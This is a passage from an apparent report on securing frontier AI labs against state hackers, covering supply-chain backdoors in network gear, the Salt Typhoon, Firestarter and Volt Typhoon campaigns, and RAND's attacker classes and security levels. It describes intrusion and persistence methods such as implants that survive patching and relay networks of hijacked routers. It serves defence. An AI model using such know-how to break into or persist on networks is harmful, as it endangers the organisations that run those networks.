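China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei has argued that the law doesn't oblige it to install backdoors, but a Chinese company would have little chance of resisting an order in court. A Chinese rule in force since 2021 may matter more in practice. It requires makers of network products to report newly discovered flaws to the government within two days, so officials can learn of a weakness before customers have a patch, without anyone planting a backdoor.

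A manufacturer that controls a device's updates can change what the device does years after the sale, and the device will accept the change because the signature is genuine. Passing an inspection at delivery therefore doesn't prove that the device is safe. This is why the company that signs the firmware usually matters more than the country of assembly.

Another premise is that hidden functions are hard to find. The FCC argued in its July order that a malicious chip could intercept, alter or reroute data, that antivirus software and firewalls are generally not designed to detect it, and that the owner usually can't patch it away. Chris McGuire, who commented in favour of the rule, added that such components run their own firmware beneath the device's operating system. These claims are technically sound, but a hidden function that steals data must also send it somewhere, and a well-isolated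 network may block or expose the transfer even if nobody finds the chip.

The argument also assumes, though its supporters seldom say so, that the rival state would choose this method. Being caught shipping a backdoor could ruin Huawei's business abroad, while exploiting an ordinary flaw is less risky and easier to deny. A state would have good reason to save a backdoor for a target it could not enter otherwise, and a frontier AI lab might be one of the few.

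### The record so far

The best-documented Chinese campaigns are weak evidence against foreign-made routers. The US Justice Department reported in 2024 that Volt Typhoon hid its attacks behind hacked home and office routers, most of them Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received updates. Salt Typhoon, which targeted telecommunications companies, used published flaws in devices from American suppliers. The agencies behind the March determination cited both campaigns as evidence against foreign routers. That is consistent with their definition, which counts an American brand's router as foreign if the company assembles it abroad. But missing patches helped the attackers, and nothing public suggests that the place of assembly did.

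Supporters of restrictions can reply that the known cases are a biased sample. Investigators find attacks that use published flaws because they know what to look for. A planted function might leave no trace, or look like a programmer's mistake if found. American networks also contain relatively little Huawei equipment, so American investigators have had few chances to find tampering in it. This reply is reasonable, so the lack of public cases is little reassurance. But it includes no example of a planted function, and it applies equally to hidden functions in American devices.

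Britain came closest to testing whether foreign equipment had been tampered with. For years, a centre funded by Huawei and supervised by British intelligence examined the company's source code. Its overseers reported serious defects in 2019, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that they resulted from Chinese state interference. The examiners could not fully confirm that the code they read matched the code running in British networks, so they could have missed a planted function. The careless engineering they did find is dangerous in itself because any attacker can exploit it.

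Discussions of foreign equipment often fail to distinguish between findings like this one, proven backdoors and mere allegations. The Crypto AG and NSA interception cases are proven, and so is the Juniper case. In December 2015 Juniper, an American manufacturer, announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls' software. The code could give an attacker administrative access and let someone monitoring VPN traffic decrypt it. Someone had inserted the code, and Juniper had then delivered the software to customers as genuine.

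The most famous story of Chinese tampering is still an allegation. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had put tiny chips on server boards made for Supermicro, an American company. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. The method is feasible, but a lab shouldn't treat the story as a known incident when it decides what to spend on inspection.

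On this record, a lab has good reason to avoid devices whose updates come from a company that a rival state can compel, because the worst outcome is severe and most products have alternative suppliers. It has much less reason to distrust a supported American switch just because it was assembled abroad. Replacing an unpatched American gateway should probably come before addressing either concern.

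### What a buyer can check

The draft SL5 standard proposes a way to meet the highest of RAND's five levels of protection, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. A lab at that level has to take supply-chain attacks seriously, and the draft contains several controls against them.

| Control in the draft | What it can catch or limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
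| Inventory of suppliers | A distrusted company behind a familiar brand | A hostile act by a supplier with a good record |
| Assessment before acceptance | Known flaws, unexpected connections, altered firmware | A function that stays dormant during testing, or arrives in a later update |
| Physical inspection | Broken seals, added or substituted parts | Changes inside a chip |
| Anti-counterfeit lists | Fakes and sellers that someone has already identified | New fakes, and genuine devices that someone has altered |
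| Several suppliers | Damage from one bad supplier | A component or factory that the suppliers share |

An inventory is useful only if it covers each device's components as well as its brand. A buyer cannot tell from Cisco's name on a switch who made the memory, the management controller or the transceivers. The FCC has proposed requiring manufacturers to disclose lists of hardware and software components, and notes that the US standards institute NIST already recommends such lists. If the FCC adopts the proposal, labs could fill in their inventories more easily and quickly identify affected devices when someone reports a bad component.

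Assessment and inspection work best against tampering in transit, because the buyer can compare the device with an honest manufacturer's published firmware and design and treat any difference as a warning. If the manufacturer is the attacker, the published firmware or design already contains the backdoor, so the device will match it. The buyer then has to work out what the firmware or chip does, which is far slower and may mean destroying the device.

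Inspecting a sample is also unlikely to catch a single altered device. If an attacker has altered one switch in a shipment of 1,000 and the lab closely inspects 50 at random, it has a 5% chance of picking the altered one. Sampling is much better at finding a fault that affects a whole batch, such as a counterfeit model or a part substituted at the factory. To find a single altered switch, the lab needs a quicker check that it can run on every device, such as comparing firmware, and should keep close inspection for the few devices whose failure would expose the weights. The lab can also make it harder to target a particular location by not telling the supplier where each switch will go.

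If a lab buys from several suppliers, an attacker who controls one of them doesn't automatically control every barrier, though this doesn't detect tampering. The draft applies the same idea to encryption by pairing devices from different suppliers. The benefit disappears if two brands use the same chip or the same contract manufacturer, which is common in network equipment. The lab also has to track firmware, patches and end-of-support dates for each extra supplier.

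All these controls are designed for a lab that buys its equipment. A lab that rents computing capacity can ask the operator for the inventory and inspection records, but it can't check the switches on arrival, because they may have been running for years by the time it signs the contract.

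## How state hackers have entered network devices and stayed in them

In the best-documented state campaigns against network devices, the attackers broke into equipment that was already in service. The group Salt Typhoon entered telecommunications carriers' routers through flaws that had patches available. Another group kept its access to Cisco firewalls after their owners had patched them. Volt Typhoon took over old home and office routers and used them to hide where its attacks came from.

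An intruder has achieved *persistence* if they still have access to a device after a restart, a password change or a patch. They can do this by installing an *implant* (malicious software). They can also change the device's own settings, for example by altering the rules on who may connect or by creating an extra account, which a search for malicious software won't find.

### Known flaws and trusted links: Salt Typhoon

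On August 27, 2025, security and intelligence agencies from 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan, published a joint account of a Chinese state campaign. NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025) lists telecommunications, government, transport, lodging and military networks among the targets. The agencies write that the activity "partially overlaps" with what security companies report under several names, including Salt Typhoon and GhostEmperor, but they don't use the name Salt Typhoon themselves.

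The attackers concentrated on carriers' large backbone routers, which move traffic between cities and countries, and on the routers at the carrier's end (provider edge) and customer's end (customer edge) of a connection. An AI lab's office or data centre will normally have a customer-edge router, which may belong to the carrier. The agencies warn that the attackers may target an edge device regardless of who owns it, because a company that doesn't interest Chinese intelligence can still provide a path to a company that does.

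According to the NSA and its partners, the attackers were having "considerable success" with published flaws and other avoidable weaknesses, and investigators had not observed them using a zero-day. The agencies told owners to deal first with five flaws in Ivanti VPN gateways, Palo Alto Networks firewalls, and Cisco routers and switches. The oldest dates from 2018, so a device that still had it in August 2025 had gone about seven years without the patch. Other attackers had used several of the remaining flaws as zero-days. Prompt patching would have protected owners from Salt Typhoon's use of those flaws, but not necessarily from the earlier attacks.

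The finding about zero-days is only partly reassuring, because the same agencies call the attackers' means of entry "a critical information gap". They know that old flaws worked in many of the cases they examined, but in others they don't know how the attackers got in. In February 2025, Cisco's researchers concluded that the attackers had used stolen credentials to log in to Cisco devices in all but one of the Salt Typhoon incidents they had investigated. Cisco has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is compatible with the agencies' account, since an intruder who takes over one router can often collect passwords for the next. Patching would have closed the five flaws but would not have stopped an attacker who had the password.

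It also would not have stopped an attacker who arrived from a partner's network. Carriers connect directly to one another and to large customers, and they often check traffic on these private links less strictly than traffic from the open internet. The agencies report that the attackers used such links to move from one network into the next. *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (TeleSemana, 2026) summarises T-Mobile's account of its own case. The attackers came in through an outside fixed-line provider's connection and impersonated a trusted router at the edge of T-Mobile's network. T-Mobile says it contained them among the network devices, before they could reach customers' calls, voicemails or texts. *T-Mobile Cuts Network Cable to Stop Salt Typhoon Hackers* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company physically cut a cable to disrupt their access.

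T-Mobile credits layers of protection and continuous monitoring. TeleSemana notes that the company has not published enough technical detail for outsiders to reconstruct the attack or verify how far it went. If T-Mobile's account is right, the weak device belonged to someone else, and T-Mobile did well because it did not trust a router just because it looked familiar. An AI lab has similar links to its cloud suppliers, carriers and perhaps contractors.

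Once inside, the attackers relied heavily on functions that the routers already had. They changed the rules on which addresses could connect, opened more ways to log in remotely, and set up tunnels that resembled ordinary traffic between sites. Some of these changes made the attackers' activity appear in the logs to come from inside the network. CISA says that the attackers often modified firmware as well as settings, and that the routers "often lack visibility and are difficult to monitor". The agencies expect any established break-in to involve repeated, large-scale theft of data, and in at least one case the attackers used tunnels to send the data to China.

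### The scale of the campaign and its aftermath

The agencies date the operations to at least 2021. The FBI dates their start to 2019, according to Nusca (2025), in *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe*, and Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data*. The campaign came to light only in 2024, three to five years after it began, but the attackers were not necessarily inside each victim's network for that long.

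Published victim counts differ mainly because they measure different things. At least nine large American telecommunications and broadband companies were breached, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. Digital Watch reports the FBI's figure of around 200 compromised American organisations. The highest count, at least 600, covers organisations that the FBI warned of the group's interest in their systems, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). An organisation could receive that warning without having been breached. The FBI's count of about 80 countries also includes places that were only targeted, so the attackers probably succeeded in fewer.

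The agencies concluded that Chinese intelligence could use the stolen data to identify people and follow their communications and movements. The targets included politicians' phones, among them Donald Trump's during the 2024 presidential campaign. A carrier's call records are far more useful for tracking people than an AI company's code would be, so Salt Typhoon is evidence of what Chinese state hackers can do with routers, but not of their interest in AI labs.

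CISA recommends three main measures against the campaign: patching flaws that attackers are known to exploit, sending devices' logs to a central server, and securing edge equipment. The full advisory also tells owners to isolate management interfaces, replace unsupported devices, and regularly compare each router's settings with the approved version. In this campaign, owners had left flaws unpatched for years, which let intruders in, but the failure to detect them probably did more damage, because an intruder can stay for years on a router that nobody monitors. Central logs help because an intruder who controls a router can erase the logs on it but would need a further break-in to erase copies held elsewhere.

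Removing the attackers piecemeal can also fail. When it announced the advisory, the NSA (2025) recommended that victims work out the full extent of the attackers' access before taking any visible action. If the owner cleans one router while the attackers still control another, the attackers learn that they have been noticed and can return by a different path. But the theft continues while the owner investigates, and the agencies accept that owners will have to weigh stopping it quickly against removing the attackers completely.

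It is unclear whether Salt Typhoon is still inside American networks. AT&T and Verizon said at the end of 2024 that their networks were secure, but outsiders have had little way to check. In August 2026, a US House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers had kept equipment, data-centre space and network connections in the United States despite federal crackdowns. One of their networks appeared in the routes to servers that Salt Typhoon used, according to *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Traffic crosses many networks on its way to a server, so this doesn't prove that the carrier took part or that the hackers still have access to American routers.

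People also disagree about whether the government could have prevented the campaign. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) revealed that a report commissioned by CISA had described the state of American telecommunications networks as "perilous" in June 2022, and that CISA withheld it for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argues that, had the government published the report at once, Congress could have imposed mandatory security standards in time to prevent the hacks. This is plausible for some of the break-ins, but the agencies and the FBI both date the campaign to before the report existed, and new standards would have taken time to write and enforce. One weakness the report described was in SS7, an old protocol that carriers use to exchange calls and messages. A former official told Gallagher that the hackers had used SS7 for some early reconnaissance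 but not to get into the American networks, so fixing it alone would not have kept them out.

The attribution to the Chinese state is about as firm as public attributions get. Agencies from 13 countries endorsed it and linked the operations to three Chinese companies that supply cyber products and services to China's Ministry of State Security and armed forces: Sichuan Juxinhe, Beijing Huanyu Tianqiong and Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie. China denies involvement, and the agencies have not published the evidence for each link. It is unclear which company or military unit carried out which intrusion, or how closely the activity in the advisory matches what any one security firm calls Salt Typhoon.

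### Persistence after the patch: ArcaneDoor and Firestarter

Installing every patch isn't enough to keep a device safe, as a campaign against Cisco firewalls shows. In May 2025 several government agencies asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X series, firewalls that also serve as VPN gateways. According to Cisco (2025), the attackers had exploited zero-days, flaws for which no patch yet existed. They had also switched off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and crashed devices to prevent analysis. Cisco judged with high confidence that they were the group behind ArcaneDoor, an espionage campaign against edge devices that it had reported in early 2024.

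Cisco released patches on September 25, 2025, the day CISA issued its emergency directive. By then, investigators had found compromised devices of six models, all of them old. Three had lost support in 2022 or 2023, and the other three were due to lose it on September 30. All six lacked Secure Boot, which checks at start-up whether a device's firmware is the manufacturer's own. Without that check, the attackers could alter the start-up code so that their access survived restarts and software upgrades. CISA said the group had been able to do this since at least 2024.

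Cisco had seen no successful compromise of a device with Secure Boot, and said with high confidence that upgrading to the fixed software would stop the attack. Computer Weekly's *UK, US urge Cisco users to ditch end-of-life security appliances* reports that British and American authorities told owners to unplug and discard firewalls that were no longer supported. This seemed to be a strong argument for replacing old equipment.

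Seven months later it looked less simple. On April 23, 2026, CISA (2026) and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an analysis of Firestarter, an implant on newer Cisco firewalls that survives both patching and ordinary restarts. It sits in the operating system underneath the firewall software and reinstalls itself when the device restarts. The attackers had placed it through the same two flaws that Cisco patched in September, on devices whose owners had not yet installed the patches. Cisco published its own list of affected products:

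| Cisco firewalls | What Cisco reported in September 2025 | Does Firestarter affect them? (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| ASA 5500-X models without Secure Boot | Attackers had compromised them and altered start-up code on some | No |
| ASA 5500-X models with Secure Boot | No successful compromise seen | No |
| Firepower 1000, 2100, 4100 and 9300 | No successful compromise seen | Yes |
| Secure Firewall 1200, 3100 and 4200 | No successful compromise seen | Yes |
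| Secure Firewall 200 and 6100 | Not listed separately | No, because they run only software that already has the fixes |

An owner who replaced an ageing 5500-X with a Firepower device in early 2025 would have avoided the altered start-up code but become exposed to Firestarter. Secure Boot protects only what it checks, and the attackers hid Firestarter elsewhere on the device. Replacement was still the right decision, because the newer device could receive fixes and the older one soon could not.

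The best-documented victim is an American civilian agency that CISA has not named. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, the attackers first installed a tool called Line Viper on one of the agency's Firepower devices, which gave them the device's configuration, credentials and encryption keys. They added Firestarter soon afterwards. CISA doesn't know exactly when, only that it was before September 25, 2025. The agency then installed the patches, but they didn't remove Firestarter. In March 2026 the attackers used it to get back in and reinstall Line Viper without needing the original flaws.

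The Record's *CISA* reports that Line Viper could set up VPN sessions that bypassed every authentication rule, and that the firewall concealed this access. The attackers also used accounts that still existed but that nobody at the agency was using.

### What patching could and could not have done

Cisco called the two entry flaws zero-days in September 2025, while Cisco Talos called them "n-day" flaws, meaning that they were already public, in April 2026. The labels differ mostly because of timing. Victims attacked before September 25 could not have patched, but owners who still hadn't patched in November were open to the same attack through a known flaw they could have fixed.

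In November 2025 CISA found that federal agencies had marked devices as "patched" after installing a version that was still vulnerable, according to TripleHelix (2025), in *ED 25-03 Guidance for Device Updates and Patching November 12, 2025*, a forum post that reproduces CISA's guidance. The agencies were under an order with a deadline and had to report the result for each device. A company that patches on its own initiative, with nobody checking the version numbers, could easily make the same mistake.

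Turning off a firewall's web-based VPN service might have helped even against the zero-days. Cisco reported that a firewall was vulnerable only if this service was on, and suggested turning it off as a temporary measure. That would disrupt work for an owner whose employees use the service to work remotely, but would make almost no difference to an owner who has it running and doesn't use it.

The agency's defences failed for longest at detection. The original directive required forensic evidence from ASA hardware exposed to the internet, but only an update for virtual firewalls and devices running Cisco's newer threat-defence software. CISA found the implant because its own monitoring of federal networks detected suspicious connections from the firewall. The April revision extended the forensic checks to nine Firepower and Secure Firewall series, including two that Cisco considers unaffected,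 and told agencies to complete them by April 24, the day after the announcement (full list in SecurityWeek). CISA was evidently unwilling to rely on patch records, or entirely on Cisco's list of affected devices.

Cisco strongly recommends upgrading the firewall to a newly fixed version and also reimaging it, which means erasing its software and reinstalling it from a clean copy. If the owner confirms a break-in, nothing in the old configuration can be trusted. Every password, certificate and encryption key then needs replacing, because an intruder who has copied a key could otherwise log back in to the clean firewall.

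Cutting the power also removes Firestarter, although an ordinary restart does not. Cisco advises against relying on cutting the power because sudden power loss can corrupt the device's storage. CISA told organisations not to unplug devices until instructed, but according to SecurityWeek it also required federal agencies to hard-reset devices by April 30. The two instructions are consistent if the checks come before the resets.

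The attribution is less settled than for Salt Typhoon. Cisco regards the group, which it tracks as UAT-4356, as state-sponsored, but neither Cisco nor CISA has named a state. Censys, which maps devices on the internet, found links between the 2024 campaign and several large Chinese networks, as well as Chinese-developed anti-censorship software. Wired's sources thought the operation appeared to serve Chinese state interests. All of this is circumstantial, since an attacker from elsewhere can rent servers in China or use Chinese software. China is the most likely suspect, but the evidence that the group is skilled and patient is much stronger than the evidence that it is Chinese.

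Coathanger, an earlier implant of the same kind as Firestarter, "survives reboots and firmware upgrades", The Stack reports. In 2022 and 2023 the attackers who used it broke into more than 20,000 firewalls made by Fortinet, an American company, and reached many companies in the defence industry, according to Dutch intelligence. Since such implants have affected two manufacturers in a few years, a lab would be unwise to assume that it can avoid them by buying a brand other than Cisco.

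### Unsupported routers as relays: Volt Typhoon

The carriers and the federal agency were harmed by weaknesses in equipment on their own networks or a partner's. Neglected equipment can also harm organizations with no tie to its owner, because hackers can relay attacks through it. Volt Typhoon broke into American infrastructure, apparently so that China could disrupt it in a future conflict. It hid its attacks behind the KV Botnet, a collection of hijacked devices that were mostly unsupported Cisco and Netgear routers.

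NCSC's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), co-signed by agencies from nine other countries, explains how such a network works. The attacker connects to an entry point, often a rented server. The traffic then passes through several hijacked devices and exits from one that is usually in the same region as the target. The target might see, for example, a connection from a household in Ohio. Attackers use these networks at every stage of an attack, from scanning for weaknesses to stealing data.

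The NCSC believes that most Chinese state-linked groups now work this way, and that several groups may share one network. One such network, Raptor Train, infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide in 2024, including routers, cameras, video recorders, firewalls and storage units. Old equipment suits the purpose because it is plentiful and easy to take over. Its owners rarely notice, because the router still provides internet access and the attacks harm someone else.

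In December 2023 the FBI, acting under court orders, removed the KV Botnet's malicious software from hundreds of American routers and cut their links to the machines controlling them. When the Justice Department announced the operation in January 2024, it warned owners that restarting a router would undo the protective changes and could leave it open to reinfection. The manufacturers no longer supported the routers, so the original weakness remained until someone replaced them.

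Volt Typhoon does not seem to have stopped for long. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in October 2026, reported new research on a three-year operation against government, defence and critical-infrastructure networks. Sources told DiMolfetta that the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities. The FBI was dismantling the group's first network roughly three years before that report, so the group may already have been preparing the second. In April, the NCSC had described the same pattern, in which operators add new devices as owners patch or retire old ones, and regularly set up new networks.

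The old routers stayed in use because their owners had little reason to replace them. A family with a ten-year-old router that works has no incentive to buy another to protect a power company it has never heard of. CISA's February 2026 order to remove unsupported edge devices covers federal agencies but not households. An AI lab that replaced every router it owns could still be attacked through thousands of old ones that belong to strangers.

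Blocking the addresses of known attackers is a weak defence, because the addresses keep changing and many belong to innocent people. The NCSC cites Mandiant's term "indicator of compromise extinction" to describe how lists of hostile addresses are out of date by the time defenders circulate them. The NCSC advises every organisation to learn what normal connections to its VPN look like and to require a second proof of identity after the password. It advises larger or more threatened organisations to admit only approved addresses and to use certificates that identify the connecting machine.

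An AI lab whose employees work from home would find some of this advice harder to follow than a factory would. The NCSC suggests asking whether the organisation would expect connections from home broadband. Such a lab would expect them every day, and a connection relayed through a hijacked router in an employee's neighbourhood looks much like the employee's own. Lists of approved addresses are also awkward to maintain when people travel or their internet provider changes their address. Machine certificates are probably more useful, because a hijacked router nearby has the right kind of address but not the certificate on the employee's laptop. They fail if the attacker steals the laptop's credentials or takes over the VPN gateway itself, as happened to the federal agency.

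The United States and its allies confidently attribute Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state, though China denies it. There is also fairly specific evidence about who runs some of the relay networks. The NCSC states that a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, controlled and managed Raptor Train, and the FBI holds the same company responsible for the intrusions of a group called Flax Typhoon. Britain sanctioned the company in December 2025, according to ADS's *Cyber agencies share advice on countering China-linked covert networks*. Attributing a single attack is much harder because several groups may share a network, and some networks also have legitimate customers who use them for ordinary browsing. A lab that traces a break-in to a known relay learns something about the attacker's suppliers but may not learn who the attacker was.

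### How the campaigns came to light

Governments and companies can report only the campaigns that somebody discovered, and the way these were discovered makes them an unusual sample. CISA noticed Firestarter because it monitors civilian agencies' networks from outside them. The firewall's own logs may not have been reliable, since this group had switched off logging on other devices. A private company normally has no outside monitor, so the same implant on its firewall might well still be there.

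Broad campaigns are also easier to discover than narrow ones. Suppose each victim has a 2% chance of noticing an intrusion in a given year. If there are 200 victims and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is about 98%, and that victim can then tell the others what to look for. Salt Typhoon had hundreds of targets and CISA described the Cisco campaign as "widespread", so both were likely to be discovered. An operation designed to steal one lab's weights could use a new flaw against a single firewall, leaving no other victim to warn the lab.

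The finding that Salt Typhoon used no zero-days may be incomplete, because a zero-day, like a planted backdoor, may leave only an unexplained break-in. Some of the cases in the agencies' "critical information gap" could be break-ins of this kind. The record therefore probably overstates the share of state intrusions that depend on missing patches. It also probably understates how long intruders stay, since the longest intrusions may still be under way.

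The public record is also lopsided because American and allied agencies write most of the advisories, and they describe Chinese and Russian operations but not their own side's. None of the public accounts of the three campaigns names a frontier AI lab as a victim, but this is weak evidence that no lab was one. The FBI has not named the organisations it warned, and a company that discovers an intruder in its router often has good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

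## Security levels proposed for AI labs, and where labs stand

A lab that can keep out criminals may have little chance against a group that can stay on a carrier's router for years. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) therefore sorts attackers into five classes by their resources and describes the security a lab would probably need to stop each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the framework to algorithmic insights in 2026, keeping the five classes and adding new defences.

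### Five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities and numbers them OC1 to OC5. Each describes a single operation rather than a country or group, so the same intelligence service might mount an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another. The figures are rough upper limits.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Existing advantages | Typical attackers |
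|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
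| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The top priorities of the most capable states |

OC3 and OC4 differ in more than money. OC4's budget of $10 million for 100 people over a year is $100,000 each, which a rich criminal group could perhaps match. But a criminal group can't intercept traffic inside a national telephone network or count on its government for legal cover. A state can also reuse a flaw it already has against another target at little extra cost, which is why RAND warns against judging a system's safety by the market price of a flaw in it.

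RAND's OC3 category is an odd mixture of crime syndicates and insiders, such as a single unhappy researcher who has almost no budget but already has access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the defences only partly overlap.

RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only the few operations those states care about most. A frontier lab should therefore expect OC4 attackers. Whether it also faces an OC5 operation depends on how badly a leading state wants its models.

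### How RAND set the levels

Each security level, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the attacker class of the same number, OC1 to OC5. The definitions are worded more cautiously at the higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, an SL4 system can likely stop most OC4 operations, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

A lab at SL4 could stop most OC4 operations and still have a substantial chance of being breached. If it has a 95% chance of stopping each operation, and ten independent operations target it, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

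For the 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior information-security staff from frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. It compiled 38 attack vectors (ways to reach or steal the weights), and the experts helped score, from 1 to 5, how feasible each was for each class of attacker. RAND normally placed a defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. It then adjusted the lists of defences in further rounds of consultation.

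Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a similar process with 20 experts. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely. The experts judged whether each attack was feasible and whether the proposed defences were adequate. The researchers used these answers to calculate "gap scores", which showed where a level was too weak or too strong for its attackers, and revised the levels accordingly.

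Their list has 44 attack vectors, including "attack of network components", which had no separate entry in the 2024 list. Most of the six vectors they added specifically for insights, such as drawing information out of an employee in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder, have little to do with networks.

The levels rest on informed opinion. Nobody has tested them by comparing how often attackers break into organisations at different levels, and such a test is hardly possible for OC5. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every class of attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A lab can therefore trust the lists for the lower levels more than those for SL4 and SL5.

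### What the levels require of network equipment

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, build on the weight levels. A lab at ISL3 has taken all the measures for ISL1 and ISL2 as well as those for SL3. It can still aim higher for one asset than the other, for example SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. These are the measures that bear most directly on network equipment:

| Level | Weights (2024) | Added for insights (2026) |
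|---|---|---|
| 1 | Updates within two weeks, or a month in difficult cases; a firewall that inspects application traffic | Intrusion detection on networks that carry insights |
| 2 | Updates, including firmware, within 7 days on personal devices and 21 on production systems; visible and trackable network devices; a separate guest network | Encrypted protocols with no fallback to old ones; secure disposal of hardware |
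| 3 | Critical updates within 2 days on personal devices and 7 on production systems; proof of identity before a device joins the network; reviewed hardware suppliers | Segmentation; hardening of devices and ports; periodic deep inspection of sensitive devices, including firmware |
| 4 | Source-code audits of hardware; automatic checks before a device gets access; hardware limits on the rate at which data leaves the weight store | Production networks physically isolated from the internet; mandatory replacement intervals; independent verification of the hardware supply chain |
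| 5 | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable supplier | Separate procurement channels for different compartments; physical transfer of data between them |

RAND's patching deadlines are examples, but they are useful for comparison. In Verizon's 2026 breach report, the median time to fully fix critical flaws that attackers are known to use was 43 days, too slow for even the SL1 deadline. CISA's June 2026 directive requires federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws on exposed devices within three days. A VPN gateway presumably counts as a production system, so a lab could meet the SL3 deadline and still leave such a flaw open four days longer than an ordinary federal agency may. RAND chose its numbers two years before the directive, and a lab would do better to treat them as maximums.

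Update deadlines don't protect a firewall whose manufacturer has stopped issuing updates, because its owner can install the last available firmware and meet the deadlines indefinitely. None of the headline measures in the benchmarks for protecting model weights mentions unsupported equipment. SL3 covers it indirectly by adopting the measures in the US standard SP 800-171, whose 2024 revision requires organisations to replace unsupported components or reduce the risk another way.

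The weight benchmark for SL1 already calls for devices with sensitive access to have modern designs, for example from the past four years. Mandatory replacement intervals first appear at ISL4, where a lab gives hardware in critical environments a short planned life and replaces it before "accumulated vulnerabilities and exposure to attacks" make the risk unmanageable. This is stricter than retiring devices at end of support, because the lab also discards equipment that still receives patches, which removes any undetected intruder on that equipment. But retirement at end of support belongs at a much lower security level. CISA already requires it of civilian agencies for edge devices, and a lab has no good reason to wait until it is defending against OC4 attackers.

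Some measures also cover less than their names suggest. "Device and port hardening" at ISL3 means removing default accounts and turning off unneeded services and physical ports, which many neglected switches need. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply it to endpoints that connect to systems holding insights, mainly laptops, workstations and servers. A lab could harden all of these and still leave a default password on the switch they plug into. RAND likewise wants "all network devices" to be visible at SL2, but its examples are computers with unencrypted disks and devices that lack multifactor authentication. A sensible security team would include routers under both measures, though an auditor working from the examples might not ask about them.

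ISL3 segmentation divides a network into zones and limits movement both between the network and the outside and between machines inside it. The separation can be virtual at this level, whereas ISL4 physically isolates the most sensitive production systems from the public internet.

Independent verification, also at ISL4, is meant to confirm that nobody intercepted and altered the hardware on its way to the lab. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would let either the manufacturer or a reputable third party do the checking, though only a third-party check would help with equipment from a distrusted company. In 2024 RAND called network cards and AI chips "a particularly large gap" in the auditing of hardware code.

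RAND deals with zero-days mainly by assuming that some barriers will fail. It requires two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if an attacker has defeated all the others, and if any layer fails in testing, RAND counts the whole system as having failed. A firewall can be one layer, but a lab whose weights would be exposed if the firewall failed has not reached SL3.

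### The known campaigns on RAND's scale

Nobody has published staff or budget figures for the Chinese campaigns against routers or the attacks on Cisco firewalls, so placing them on the scale means judging from what the attackers did.

Salt Typhoon fits OC4 best. It lasted for years, reached targets in dozens of countries and had the support of several companies that served Chinese intelligence and the armed forces. But its known methods of entry, exploiting published flaws and using stolen passwords, are within reach of a single competent hacker. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials and misconfigurations as feasible openings even for OC1.

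A carrier that met the SL1 deadline would have closed the oldest of the five priority flaws years before the agencies' warning, but it would still not have been safe from Salt Typhoon. Capable attackers use old flaws because doing so takes little effort and reveals nothing valuable. If a carrier has closed those flaws, attackers can try a partner's network, an employee or a zero-day.

The group behind ArcaneDoor and Firestarter also looks like OC4. It used zero-days and implants that survived patches, and it worked to thwart investigators. These techniques alone don't prove the group is OC4, since RAND advises labs at SL3 to assume that their attackers may have zero-days too. The group also kept quiet access to government firewalls for months with no sign of a ransom demand, which is stronger evidence because a criminal gang would have little use for such access.

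Volt Typhoon took over unsupported home routers, which an OC2 attacker could do. But it then used them for years to get into power companies and other infrastructure, apparently in preparation for war, and a campaign like that takes an organisation of at least OC4. China might well consider the task important enough for an OC5 operation, but a smaller one could explain all the public evidence.

The same is true of the other two campaigns, so the public record contains no clear OC5 attack on network devices. This is not very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

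If OC4 is the right rating for all three, the corresponding security level is SL4. Measures from SL1 to SL3 would have prevented many of the individual break-ins, but a lab with only those measures should not expect to keep out the same groups if they targeted it specifically.

### The SL5 Task Force and its draft

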